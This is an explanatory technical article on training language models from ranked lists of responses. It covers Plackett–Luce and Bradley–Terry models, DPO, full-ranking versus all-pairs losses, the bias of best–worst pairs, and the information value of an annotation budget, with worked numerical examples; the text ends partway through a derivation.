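# Learning from ranked lists of responses in preference optimisation: objectives, information and the use of an annotation budget

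## What a ranked list of responses is and how models are trained on it

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which responses are better. It normally comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. Imitation has limits because ideal answers are slow and expensive to write, and there is seldom a single correct way to achieve qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write a perfect one.

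In the simplest judgement of this kind, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better one. The annotator may be a person or another model. A developer can also show the annotator K responses to the same prompt and ask for an order from best to worst. Here, the K responses form a *response list*, and one annotator's order of them is a *ranking annotation*. If the annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, the ranking gives three comparisons from one reading of the prompt: A over B, A over C and B over C. A list of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 such pairs, so a list of nine contains 36.

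### Where ranked lists come from

Developers first moved beyond pairs to save effort. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries, reasoning that more options would spread the effort of reading and understanding the prompt. In early experiments they had asked for absolute scores, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Picking the best of four gives top-choice feedback, which identifies the best response but does not rank the other three.

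OpenAI collected full rankings for InstructGPT, the instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its hired labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, again to speed up collection, and the training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts. In the labelling interface, they first rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses that seemed about equally good, but dropped the tied pairs before training.

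These rankings are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best of four responses about 60% of the time on two tasks they had designed themselves, where random guessing would give 25%. A ranking is therefore better thought of as one draw from the range of orders that reasonable annotators might give, and any method that learns from rankings has to allow for this variation.

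In many current projects, models rank the responses instead of people. Developers sample several responses to each prompt from the model they are about to train. A reward model (a network that scores responses) or a general-purpose language model acting as a judge then scores them, and sorting by score produces the ranking. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt, ran a separate model over every pair, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using an in-house reward model to score sampled responses to writing prompts, as part of a set of more than 100,000 preference pairs.

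*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes one such pipeline in more detail. The developers had no resources for human labels, so they sampled four candidates for each prompt and scored them with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ranked the four on a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. They took the highest-scoring eligible candidate as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring of the other three as the rejected one, and discarded the remaining two. They kept the pair only if the preferred response had the longer final answer and the two composite scores differed by at least 1.0.

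Ranked data are much more common than training on rankings, because developers often cut a list down to pairs, or to a single pair, before training. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) starts from the observation that a ranking contains more relative information than a pair. How much more is harder to say, and it depends on a model of how rankings arise.

### Worth, reward and the probability of an order

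A statistical model of rankings has to give every possible order a probability. The usual one assigns each response a positive number, its *worth*, and an annotator is more likely to pick a response with a higher worth. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to an axiom that Luce proposed in 1959, which states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. Under this axiom, the probability that an annotator picks a given response from a set is its worth divided by the total worth of all responses in the set.

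Suppose A has worth 4, B has worth 2 and C has worth 1. If the annotator sees only A and B, A wins with probability 4/(4+2), or 2/3. This two-response case is the *Bradley–Terry model*, after the authors of a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It is usually more convenient to work with the logarithm of the worth, which is the response's *reward*. Here the rewards are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the model becomes

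$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "ranks above" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends this to a list by repeating the choice. The annotator picks the best response from all K, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive choices gives the probability of the whole order:

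$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

When K = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the formula to model a labeller who receives a prompt and K sampled responses and ranks the responses.

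For the three responses above, the annotator picks A first with probability 4/7, then B over C with probability 2/3. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.381. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five orders.

| Order | First choice × second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 |
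| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 0.095 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 0.048 |

Even the correct order occurs in fewer than two out of five rankings, and the worst response comes first in one out of seven. The probabilities of the three orders that place A above B sum to 0.667, the same 2/3 as when C was absent, so the list and pair models are consistent.

Turner and colleagues also describe an equivalent model in which the annotator perceives each response's reward with a random error, drawn from an extreme value distribution, and sorts the responses by perceived reward. Each response has one error, which affects every comparison involving that response. For example, an annotator who overrates C tends to place it too high against both A and B. The pairs within one ranking are therefore not independent evidence.

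The model does not allow ties, which OpenAI's labellers were encouraged to report, although Turner and colleagues implement an extension that does. Luce's axiom is also doubtful when two responses are nearly the same. If a near-copy of A, also with worth 4, is added to the list of three, the axiom implies that the chance of B coming first falls from 2/7 to 2/11, even though the copy offers the annotator nothing new. Lists of samples from a single language model may well contain near-copies.

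Multiplying all three worths by ten leaves every probability in the table unchanged, because each is a ratio. This is equivalent to adding the same constant to every reward. Rankings can therefore show only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, not their absolute level.

### Fitting a reward model

The older way of using preference data has two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the collected rankings most probable. A reward model that gives A, B and C equal scores assigns the order A, B, C a probability of 1/6. Training on many rankings of these responses pushes the scores apart, and the probability rises towards 0.381 if the true worths are 4, 2 and 1.

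In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that it produces responses with high scores. Developers add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Writing $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's probability, the aim is to find

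$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the constant β sets its weight. Without this penalty, the language model can drift towards unusual responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

InstructGPT used this approach, except that OpenAI fitted its reward model to all the pairs in each ranking rather than to the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole order. Reward models used in practice are also more flexible than the one Zhu and colleagues analyse, which is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. Only the weights are learned, and this simplification makes exact statements about the model's accuracy possible.

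### Direct preference optimisation

The two stages are cumbersome, since they involve training a second network and then repeatedly sampling from the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to go from preferences to the language model in one stage. Their method, DPO for short, rests on the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. For each prompt, maximising it is the same as minimising

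$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. It does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best language model for the reward $r$. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

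The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every text the model could write, which is very expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, is the *implicit reward*, $s_\theta(x,y)$. A developer can calculate it for any response by asking the two models for its probability. The second term is still out of reach, but it is a constant that depends only on the prompt, and constants of that kind have no effect on preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

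$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The same cancellation works for a ranking of any length. Every response in the list answers the same prompt, so every reward contains the same constant $c = \beta \log Z(x)$. Each factor of the Plackett–Luce formula then becomes

$$\frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y_k) + c}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_\theta(x,y_j) + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_\theta(x,y_k)}}{e^{c} \sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_\theta(x,y_j)}} = \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{s_\theta(x,y_j)}}.$$

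In the running example, suppose $e^c$ is 10. The implicit rewards then correspond to worths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first choice has probability 0.4/0.7, which is still 4/7, and the second has probability 0.2/0.3, which is still 2/3. The argument requires all the responses to share a prompt. An explicit reward model could in principle learn from comparing answers to two different prompts, but in DPO the two constants would differ and would not cancel.

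When β is small, a modest preference in the data can imply a near-total preference in the language model, at least at the exact optimum. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the formula for $\pi^*$ makes A more probable than B by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 2 when β is 1, and 1,024 when β is 0.1, which is the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments and the value in *Index SLM Technical Report*.

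Rafailov and colleagues derived the version of DPO for rankings in an appendix but ran their experiments on pairs. In one experiment, they sampled four film-review continuations for each of 25,000 prompts and turned every list of four into its six possible pairs. DPO is still usually trained on pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent family of Japanese and English models, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on pairs, with no reinforcement learning.

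### What an annotation budget buys

Whether the data are used to train a reward model or directly in DPO, an annotation budget can be spent on more prompts, more responses per prompt, or more annotators per list. A budget that covers 600 readings of a response could pay for one annotator on each of 300 prompts with two responses, one on each of 75 prompts with eight, or two on each of 100 prompts with three. These plans do not cost quite the same, because annotators also have to read the prompts, and the first plan has 300 of them while the second has only 75. This saving led Ziegler and colleagues to use lists of four responses.

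Developers make these choices routinely, though not always deliberately. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) separates the choice of which prompts to annotate from the choice of which responses to compare for a given prompt, and tests each separately. In one experiment, the selection method chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In another, it chose one pair from eight candidate responses to the same prompt. The third use of the budget, repeated annotation, has mostly served to measure agreement. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different labellers for that purpose. Repeating an automatic annotation may add no information, since a fixed reward model always returns the same scores for the same responses.

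The best way to spend an annotation budget depends on how the training procedure uses a ranking. If the loss function uses only the top and bottom responses, the annotator's work in ranking the middle ones is wasted, which alone may make a long list poor value. Dividing a budget sensibly between prompts, responses and annotators therefore requires first choosing a loss and then working out how much each extra response in a list adds.

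## The likelihood of a whole ranking and its replacement by pairs

The Plackett–Luce formula leads directly to a loss function. Suppose an annotator has ranked K responses, and let $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be the rewards that the model in training gives them, numbered in the annotator's order from best to worst. The *full-ranking loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability of that order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

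The sum stops at K−1 because the last response has no competitors left. The *all-pairs loss* starts from the same ranking, cuts it into its K(K−1)/2 pairs, and adds up their Bradley–Terry losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\sum_{j<k} \log \sigma(r_j - r_k).$$

OpenAI used the all-pairs loss for InstructGPT's reward model. In DPO, a developer puts the implicit reward in place of $r$ in either formula.

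For the responses A, B and C, with worths 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\log\tfrac{4}{7} - \log\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.965, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\log\tfrac{2}{3} - \log\tfrac{4}{5} - \log\tfrac{2}{3} = 1.034.$$

A model that gave all three responses the same reward would have a full-ranking loss of 1.792 and an all-pairs loss of 2.079. When the ranking is complete, using pairs does not save computation. Both losses need one reward per response, and for a list of nine responses the full-ranking loss has eight terms while the all-pairs loss has 36.

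### Pairs from one ranking share their errors

Adding the losses of several pairs amounts to multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the pairs are independent. The table compares this product with the true Plackett–Luce probability of each order. It also gives the expected count of each order in 105 rankings, a number chosen so that every count is whole.

| Order | Count in 105 rankings | Plackett–Luce probability | Product of the three pair probabilities |
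|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 0.381 | 0.356 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 0.229 | 0.178 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Total | 105 | 1.000 | 0.822 |

The products sum to only 0.822. The remaining 0.178 is the probability that three separate comparisons give a circular result, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

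The counts show the dependence. A is above C in 84 of the 105 rankings (80%), and in 60 of the 70 rankings that place A above B (86%). The annotator's single error in judging A affects both comparisons. If the annotator also placed B above C, the pair A over C adds no information, because it follows from the other two.

A developer who treats the pairs as independent will therefore be overconfident. With three equally good responses, the variance of the all-pairs estimate is a third larger than the usual formula for independent comparisons gives.

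### Why the all-pairs estimate still converges

Dependence makes the estimate noisier, but it does not move the value to which the estimate converges. The expected all-pairs loss is the sum of the expected losses of the individual pairs, and the expectation of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are independent. For A and B, if $q$ is the model's probability that A wins, the expected loss is

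$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log q - \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q = 2/3$. The same argument applies to every other pair. The true rewards give all the pairs their correct probabilities at once, so they minimise the whole sum.

This argument holds only if A beats B as often inside the list as it would if C were absent. That is true in the running example and in the Plackett–Luce model generally. As *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes, the model's distribution over rankings of any subset of the items is also Plackett–Luce, with the same worths. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters minimise the expected all-pairs loss even when the reward is a nonlinear function of them, as it is in a neural network. But if the network cannot represent the true rewards, minimising the two losses may lead to different approximations.

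Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, interpret the all-pairs loss in terms of average ranks. When every item has its own free reward, minimising the loss gives rewards whose predicted average ranks match the observed ones. For A, B and C, the predicted average ranks at the true worths are 1.53, 2 and 2.47. The all-pairs estimate depends only on the items' average ranks, so any two sets of rankings of the same list with the same average ranks give the same estimate.

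The full-ranking loss uses more information than the average ranks. Suppose one annotator returns A, B, C and another returns C, B, A. All three responses have an average rank of 2, so the all-pairs estimate gives them equal worths. The full-ranking estimate gives B a worth 1.41 times that of A or C. B lost both choices among three and won both choices between two, whereas A and C each lost one choice between two. Under Plackett–Luce, losing a choice between two is stronger evidence against a response than losing a choice among three.

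Han and Xu also prove that both estimates converge for every item at once as the number of items grows. They assume that the rewards stay within a fixed range, that no list exceeds a fixed length, and that the comparisons connect the items well enough. In the simplest case, where all lists have the same length and are equally likely, each item needs to appear in slightly more than $(\log N)^3$ comparisons, where $N$ is the number of items. In preference data for language models, however, a response usually appears in a single list, so learning depends on a reward model that shares its parameters across prompts.

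### Error bounds for a linear reward model

The linear reward model that Zhu and colleagues analyse shares its parameters in this way:

$$r(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y) \rangle.$$

Here the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ contains $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, such as the output of a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. The vector $\theta^*$ holds the true weights. The norm of $\phi(x,y)$ is at most $L$, and the norm of $\theta^*$ is at most $B$. The data consist of $n$ prompts, each with $K$ responses and one ranking drawn from the Plackett–Luce model.

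Zhu and colleagues call the estimate that minimises the full-ranking loss MLE$_K$, and the one that minimises the all-pairs loss MLE$_2$. To measure the error of an estimate $\hat\theta$, they use

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac{2}{nK(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j<k} \Big\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*,\; \phi(x_i,y_{ij}) - \phi(x_i,y_{ik}) \Big\rangle^2.$$

This is the squared error in the estimated reward gap, averaged over all the pairs in the data. It is a weak measure because it excludes errors in directions in which no pair in the data differs.

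If the data cover every direction, the bounds take a simple form. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta_K - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C K^2 \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_K^2\, n}}, \qquad \|\hat\theta_2 - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\gamma_K = e^{-4LB}$ and $\gamma_2 = 1/(2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB})$. Both bounds halve when the number of rankings quadruples, and both become much weaker as the possible range of rewards widens. Very large reward gaps are hard to measure because the better response nearly always wins.

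The full-ranking bound has an extra factor of K², which is 16 for lists of four and 81 for lists of nine. Zhu and colleagues think this factor probably comes from a loose proof. If it were real, it would favour the all-pairs loss, and more strongly for longer lists. Their proof for the full-ranking loss bounds the noise in the gradient by a worst case that grows with K, but uses a curvature that does not grow with K. In the all-pairs proof, the curvature grows with the number of pairs and cancels the noise. The case K = 2 supports their reading, because the two losses are then identical but the bounds still differ.

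They restrict the analysis to short lists anyway, arguing that people struggle to compare many items. They cite a recommendation of no more than seven, though OpenAI's labellers sometimes ranked nine responses.

### Why the full-ranking estimate is more precise

Upper bounds are a poor way to compare two estimators, since one bound may simply be looser than the other. Theorem 4.3 in Zhu and colleagues' paper instead gives the distribution of each estimate when $n$ is large:

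$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_K - \theta^*) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \mathcal{I}^{-1}), \qquad \sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_2 - \theta^*) \to \mathcal{N}(0, V).$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the *Fisher information* in one ranking, a measure of how precisely the data can fix the parameters. Let $p_{jk}$ be the probability that the annotator's $j$-th choice, made from the responses still left, falls on the response ranked $k$-th. Then

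$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k,k' \ge j} p_{jk}\, p_{jk'}\, (\phi_k - \phi_{k'})(\phi_k - \phi_{k'})^{\top}\right].$$

Each successive choice adds its own term. A choice is informative when the remaining responses have different features and the outcome is uncertain. The printed theorem omits the factor of ½, but the matching calculation in the paper's appendix includes it, and setting K = 2 confirms that it is needed.

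The variance of the all-pairs estimate is $V = H^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[GG^\top]\, H^{-1}$, where $G$ is the gradient of the all-pairs loss for one ranking and $H$ is the average curvature of that loss. If the pairs were independent, $\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]$ would equal $H$ and the formula would reduce to $H^{-1}$, but the pairs share errors, so the two matrices differ.

When the model is correct, a maximum likelihood estimate has the smallest possible asymptotic variance, by a standard theorem in statistics. $V$ therefore cannot be smaller than $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$ in any direction. Both estimates converge to the truth, but MLE$_K$ needs no more rankings than MLE$_2$ to reach a given precision, and usually fewer. The theorem does not give the size of the saving, which depends on the length of the list and how far apart the responses are.

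Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in a small simulation. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights from a Gaussian distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both estimates. Both errors fell as the number of rankings grew. The full-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. They plot the errors but do not tabulate them. The result agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence about large reward models trained on human rankings, because the simulated annotators followed Plackett–Luce exactly and the reward had only three parameters.

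### Accurate reward gaps can still give a bad policy

A developer ultimately cares about the responses that the trained model gives. Zhu and colleagues measure the quality of these responses by the *suboptimality gap*, the true reward that the learned policy loses compared with the best policy. They show that a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward can fail even when the error measure above goes to zero.

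Their example has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of responses 1 and 2, and a single comparison of responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but still wins their comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first weight a positive value, which makes responses 1 and 2 both look better than they are. The policy then picks one of them instead of response 4 and loses at least one unit of reward. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not help, because they carry no information about the first weight. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected suboptimality gap is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

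Their remedy is *pessimism*. The developer constructs a set of plausible weights around the estimate and chooses the policy with the best reward under the least favourable weights in the set. This in effect subtracts a penalty from each response's estimated reward, and the penalty is large when the data contain little information about that response. Responses 1 and 2 depend on the poorly measured first weight, so their penalties are large. Response 4 never appears in the data, but its advantage over response 3 depends only on the second weight, which the $n-1$ comparisons measure well. With pessimism, the suboptimality gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a simulation with up to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each sample size, the ordinary policy stayed poor while the pessimistic policy's gap shrank towards zero.

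The same problem can arise with longer lists, whichever loss the developer uses, because a pair is a list of two. The guarantee for pessimism also requires the data to cover the features of the best responses. The exact form of pessimism is difficult to apply to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the reference model has a similar effect, since it discourages responses unlike those in the data.

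### When the annotator gives only part of the order

The argument for the all-pairs loss requires each pair to appear with its correct odds. A complete ranking ensures this, because it includes every pair in the list whatever the annotator decides. With a partial ranking, the annotator's choices determine which pairs appear, and this can change the odds.

When an annotator names only the worst of A, B and C, recording a win over it for each of the other two can distort the odds between pairs. In 105 annotations, C comes last 64 times, B 30 times and A 11 times. The data would contain 64 wins for A over C and 11 for C over A, which gives odds of 5.8 to 1 when the true odds are 4 to 1. More annotations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

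In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), Khetan and Oh explain when this happens. They use *rank-breaking* to mean turning a ranking into pairs and treating the pairs as independent. It is more appealing for partial rankings, because the exact likelihood is a sum over every complete order that fits the annotator's answer, which can take a lot of computation. If an annotator reveals only which response came ninth, for example, the eight above it could be in any of 40,320 orders.

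Khetan and Oh report a result by Azari Soufiani and colleagues that identifies which pairs give a consistent estimate, meaning one that converges to the truth as the amount of data grows. A *separator* is an item that divides all the other items in the list into those above it and those below it, with at least one below. Each separator can be paired with all the items below it, provided those pairs have equal weight. Using any other pair makes the estimate inconsistent in general.

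One of their examples has six items. The annotator places a above b and d, b above c, both c and d above e, and e above f. This answer implies 13 pairs. Only a and e are separators, so a consistent method keeps five pairs for a and one for e, and discards the other seven. Some of the discarded pairs, such as b over c, are true of the annotator's order, but they are unsafe to use because whether they appear depends on how the ranking turned out.

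The rule follows from the successive choices in a Plackett–Luce ranking. At each choice, any two remaining items $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $w_i/W$ and $w_j/W$ of being chosen, where $w$ is an item's worth and $W$ is the total worth of all remaining items. Pairing the chosen item with every other remaining item therefore gives $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $i$ in the correct ratio, $w_i/w_j$. For example, if A comes first in 60 of 105 rankings, B in 30 and C in 15, pairing the first item with the others gives A over C 60 times and C over A 15 times, which is odds of 4 to 1.

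This is why top-choice feedback can safely be converted into pairs. Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves*, use this conversion to learn which set of products to offer customers who each pick one item. For every pair, they count how often customers chose $i$ when $j$ was also on offer, and the reverse. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, use the same conversion to search for the best item. They compare groups of candidates with a strong reference item and drop the candidates that beat it too rarely.

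A complete ranking is a series of such choices, and the all-pairs loss combines the safe pairs from every position. The positions can have different weights. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) recommends a weighted combination of each position's pairs for Plackett–Luce, and a different set of pairs for models in which the annotator's random errors are symmetric. Khetan and Oh show that, for partial rankings, weighting positions equally can be much less accurate than the best weighting.

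The rule also matters when a developer drops tied pairs, as OpenAI did. If the middle two of four responses tie, the remaining pairs compare each of these two with the worst response but not with each other, which breaks the rule. The theory doesn't establish how much harm this does, because Khetan and Oh assume that the form of the partial ranking is fixed in advance, while labellers declare ties after reading the responses.

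### The bias of best–worst pairs

Many pipelines keep only one pair from each list, the top and bottom responses. This *best–worst pair* takes little compute to use and has a clear winner, but it breaks the rule because it compares the top response only with the bottom one.

The bias is easy to calculate for three responses $i$, $j$ and $k$. The pair records $i$ over $j$ only when the full order is $i, k, j$, and $j$ over $i$ only when it is $j, k, i$. The odds are therefore

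$$\frac{P(i,k,j)}{P(j,k,i)} = \frac{\dfrac{w_i}{W} \cdot \dfrac{w_k}{w_k + w_j}}{\dfrac{w_j}{W} \cdot \dfrac{w_k}{w_k + w_i}} = \frac{w_i\,(w_i + w_k)}{w_j\,(w_j + w_k)},$$

when they should be $w_i/w_j$. For A over C, with B in the middle, they are (4 × 6)/(1 × 3), or 8 to 1, and the truth is 4 to 1. The counts agree: 40 rankings have the order A, B, C and five have the order C, B, A.

The table compares several ways of forming pairs from rankings of the three responses.

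| Pairs kept | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Best response against each of the others | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 2.73 | 2.13 | 5.82 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| Best against worst | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8.00 |

Best–worst pairs exaggerate every reward gap because two close responses rarely end up at opposite ends of the list with the worse one on top. Comparing only neighbours understates the gaps. A random pair from each list, chosen without looking at the ranks, would introduce no bias. This would discard most of the annotator's work, but the estimate would still converge to the true rewards.

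In this example, best–worst pairs exaggerate the gaps by different factors, so a developer cannot fully correct the scale by changing β in DPO or dividing the rewards by a constant, as they could if the factors were equal. On the logarithmic scale, the true gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 0.693. Best–worst pairs stretch the first to 1.204, a factor of 1.74, and the second to 0.875, a factor of 1.26. Dividing both by 1.5 would restore the gap from A to C, but A would still seem further from B than B is from C.

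How much the gap is stretched depends on the third response, $k$. If $k$ is very poor, the extra factor $(w_i+w_k)/(w_j+w_k)$ is close to $w_i/w_j$, and the logarithmic gap nearly doubles. If $k$ is very good, the factor is close to one and the bias almost disappears. The same two responses can therefore appear to have different reward gaps in different lists.

A developer could not detect this by checking how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs from this list. The odds in the last row of the table are consistent with one another, since 3.33 × 2.40 = 8.00, and they exactly match a Bradley–Terry model with worths of 8, 2.4 and 1.

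With three responses the order is still correct, so a policy that only has to pick the best one is unaffected. But the policy DPO learns also depends on the size of the reward gaps. If the reference model gives A and C equal probability and β is 0.1, the exact optimum for the true rewards makes A about a million times as probable as C. Training on best–worst pairs makes it about a billion times as probable. A model that shares parameters across prompts must also fit different distortions from different lists, which could in principle put some responses in the wrong order.

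A developer can use best–worst pairs without this bias by replacing the Bradley–Terry probability with the probability of the event the annotator reported. For three responses, this is the numerator in the calculation above. The developer then has to keep the middle responses and compute their rewards, even though their order is unknown. For a list of eight, a direct calculation sums over the 720 possible orders of the middle six.

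These odds assume that each ranking is a noisy draw from Plackett–Luce, as a person's ranking might be. If a fixed reward model sorts the responses by exact score, A is above C every time, however the developer forms the pairs, so there are no true odds of 4 to 1 to distort. Maximum likelihood would push the gap between A and C towards infinity, and its final size would depend on when training stops and on any regularisation. The bias calculation therefore does not carry over directly to score-based pipelines such as that of *CantoneseLLM v2*. It applies when people rank the responses, or when a judge model's rankings vary between runs in roughly the way Plackett–Luce describes.

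## How much a longer ranking teaches

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but these pairs share errors, so the ranking provides far less information than 36 separate comparisons. Fisher information measures how much less. A convenient unit is one comparison of two responses picked at random from the same list. If a ranking is worth five such comparisons, a developer who collects only random comparisons needs about five times as many annotations to estimate the rewards equally well.

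### The information in one list

If all $K$ responses have equal worth, an annotator choosing the best of $m$ of them picks each with probability $1/m$. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's reward is $1 - 1/m$ if the annotator picks that response and $-1/m$ if not. Fisher information is the variance of this derivative, which is $\frac{1}{m}(1-\frac{1}{m})$. The sum over the $m$ responses is $1 - 1/m$.

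A single comparison has $m = 2$, so its total is ½. A full ranking is a choice among K responses, then among K−1, and so on down to two, which gives

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K.$$

With equal worths, a ranking and a random comparison both spread their information evenly over all the reward gaps in the list, so their totals can be compared directly. The comparison's total is ½, so a full ranking carries as much information as $2(K - H_K)$ comparisons. For three responses, this is (2/3 + 1/2) ÷ 1/2, or 2.33. Top-choice feedback includes only the first choice, so it carries as much information as $2(K-1)/K$ comparisons.

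The all-pairs loss needs a longer calculation, because its precision depends on both its curvature and the variance of its gradient. A list of K responses has K−1 independent reward gaps. Along each of them, the curvature is

$$h = \frac{K}{4}.$$

The gradient depends on how many other responses each response beats. This number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K−1, so its variance is $(K^2-1)/12$. Adding this up over K responses and dividing by the K−1 gaps gives a gradient variance of

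$$g = \frac{K(K+1)}{12}.$$

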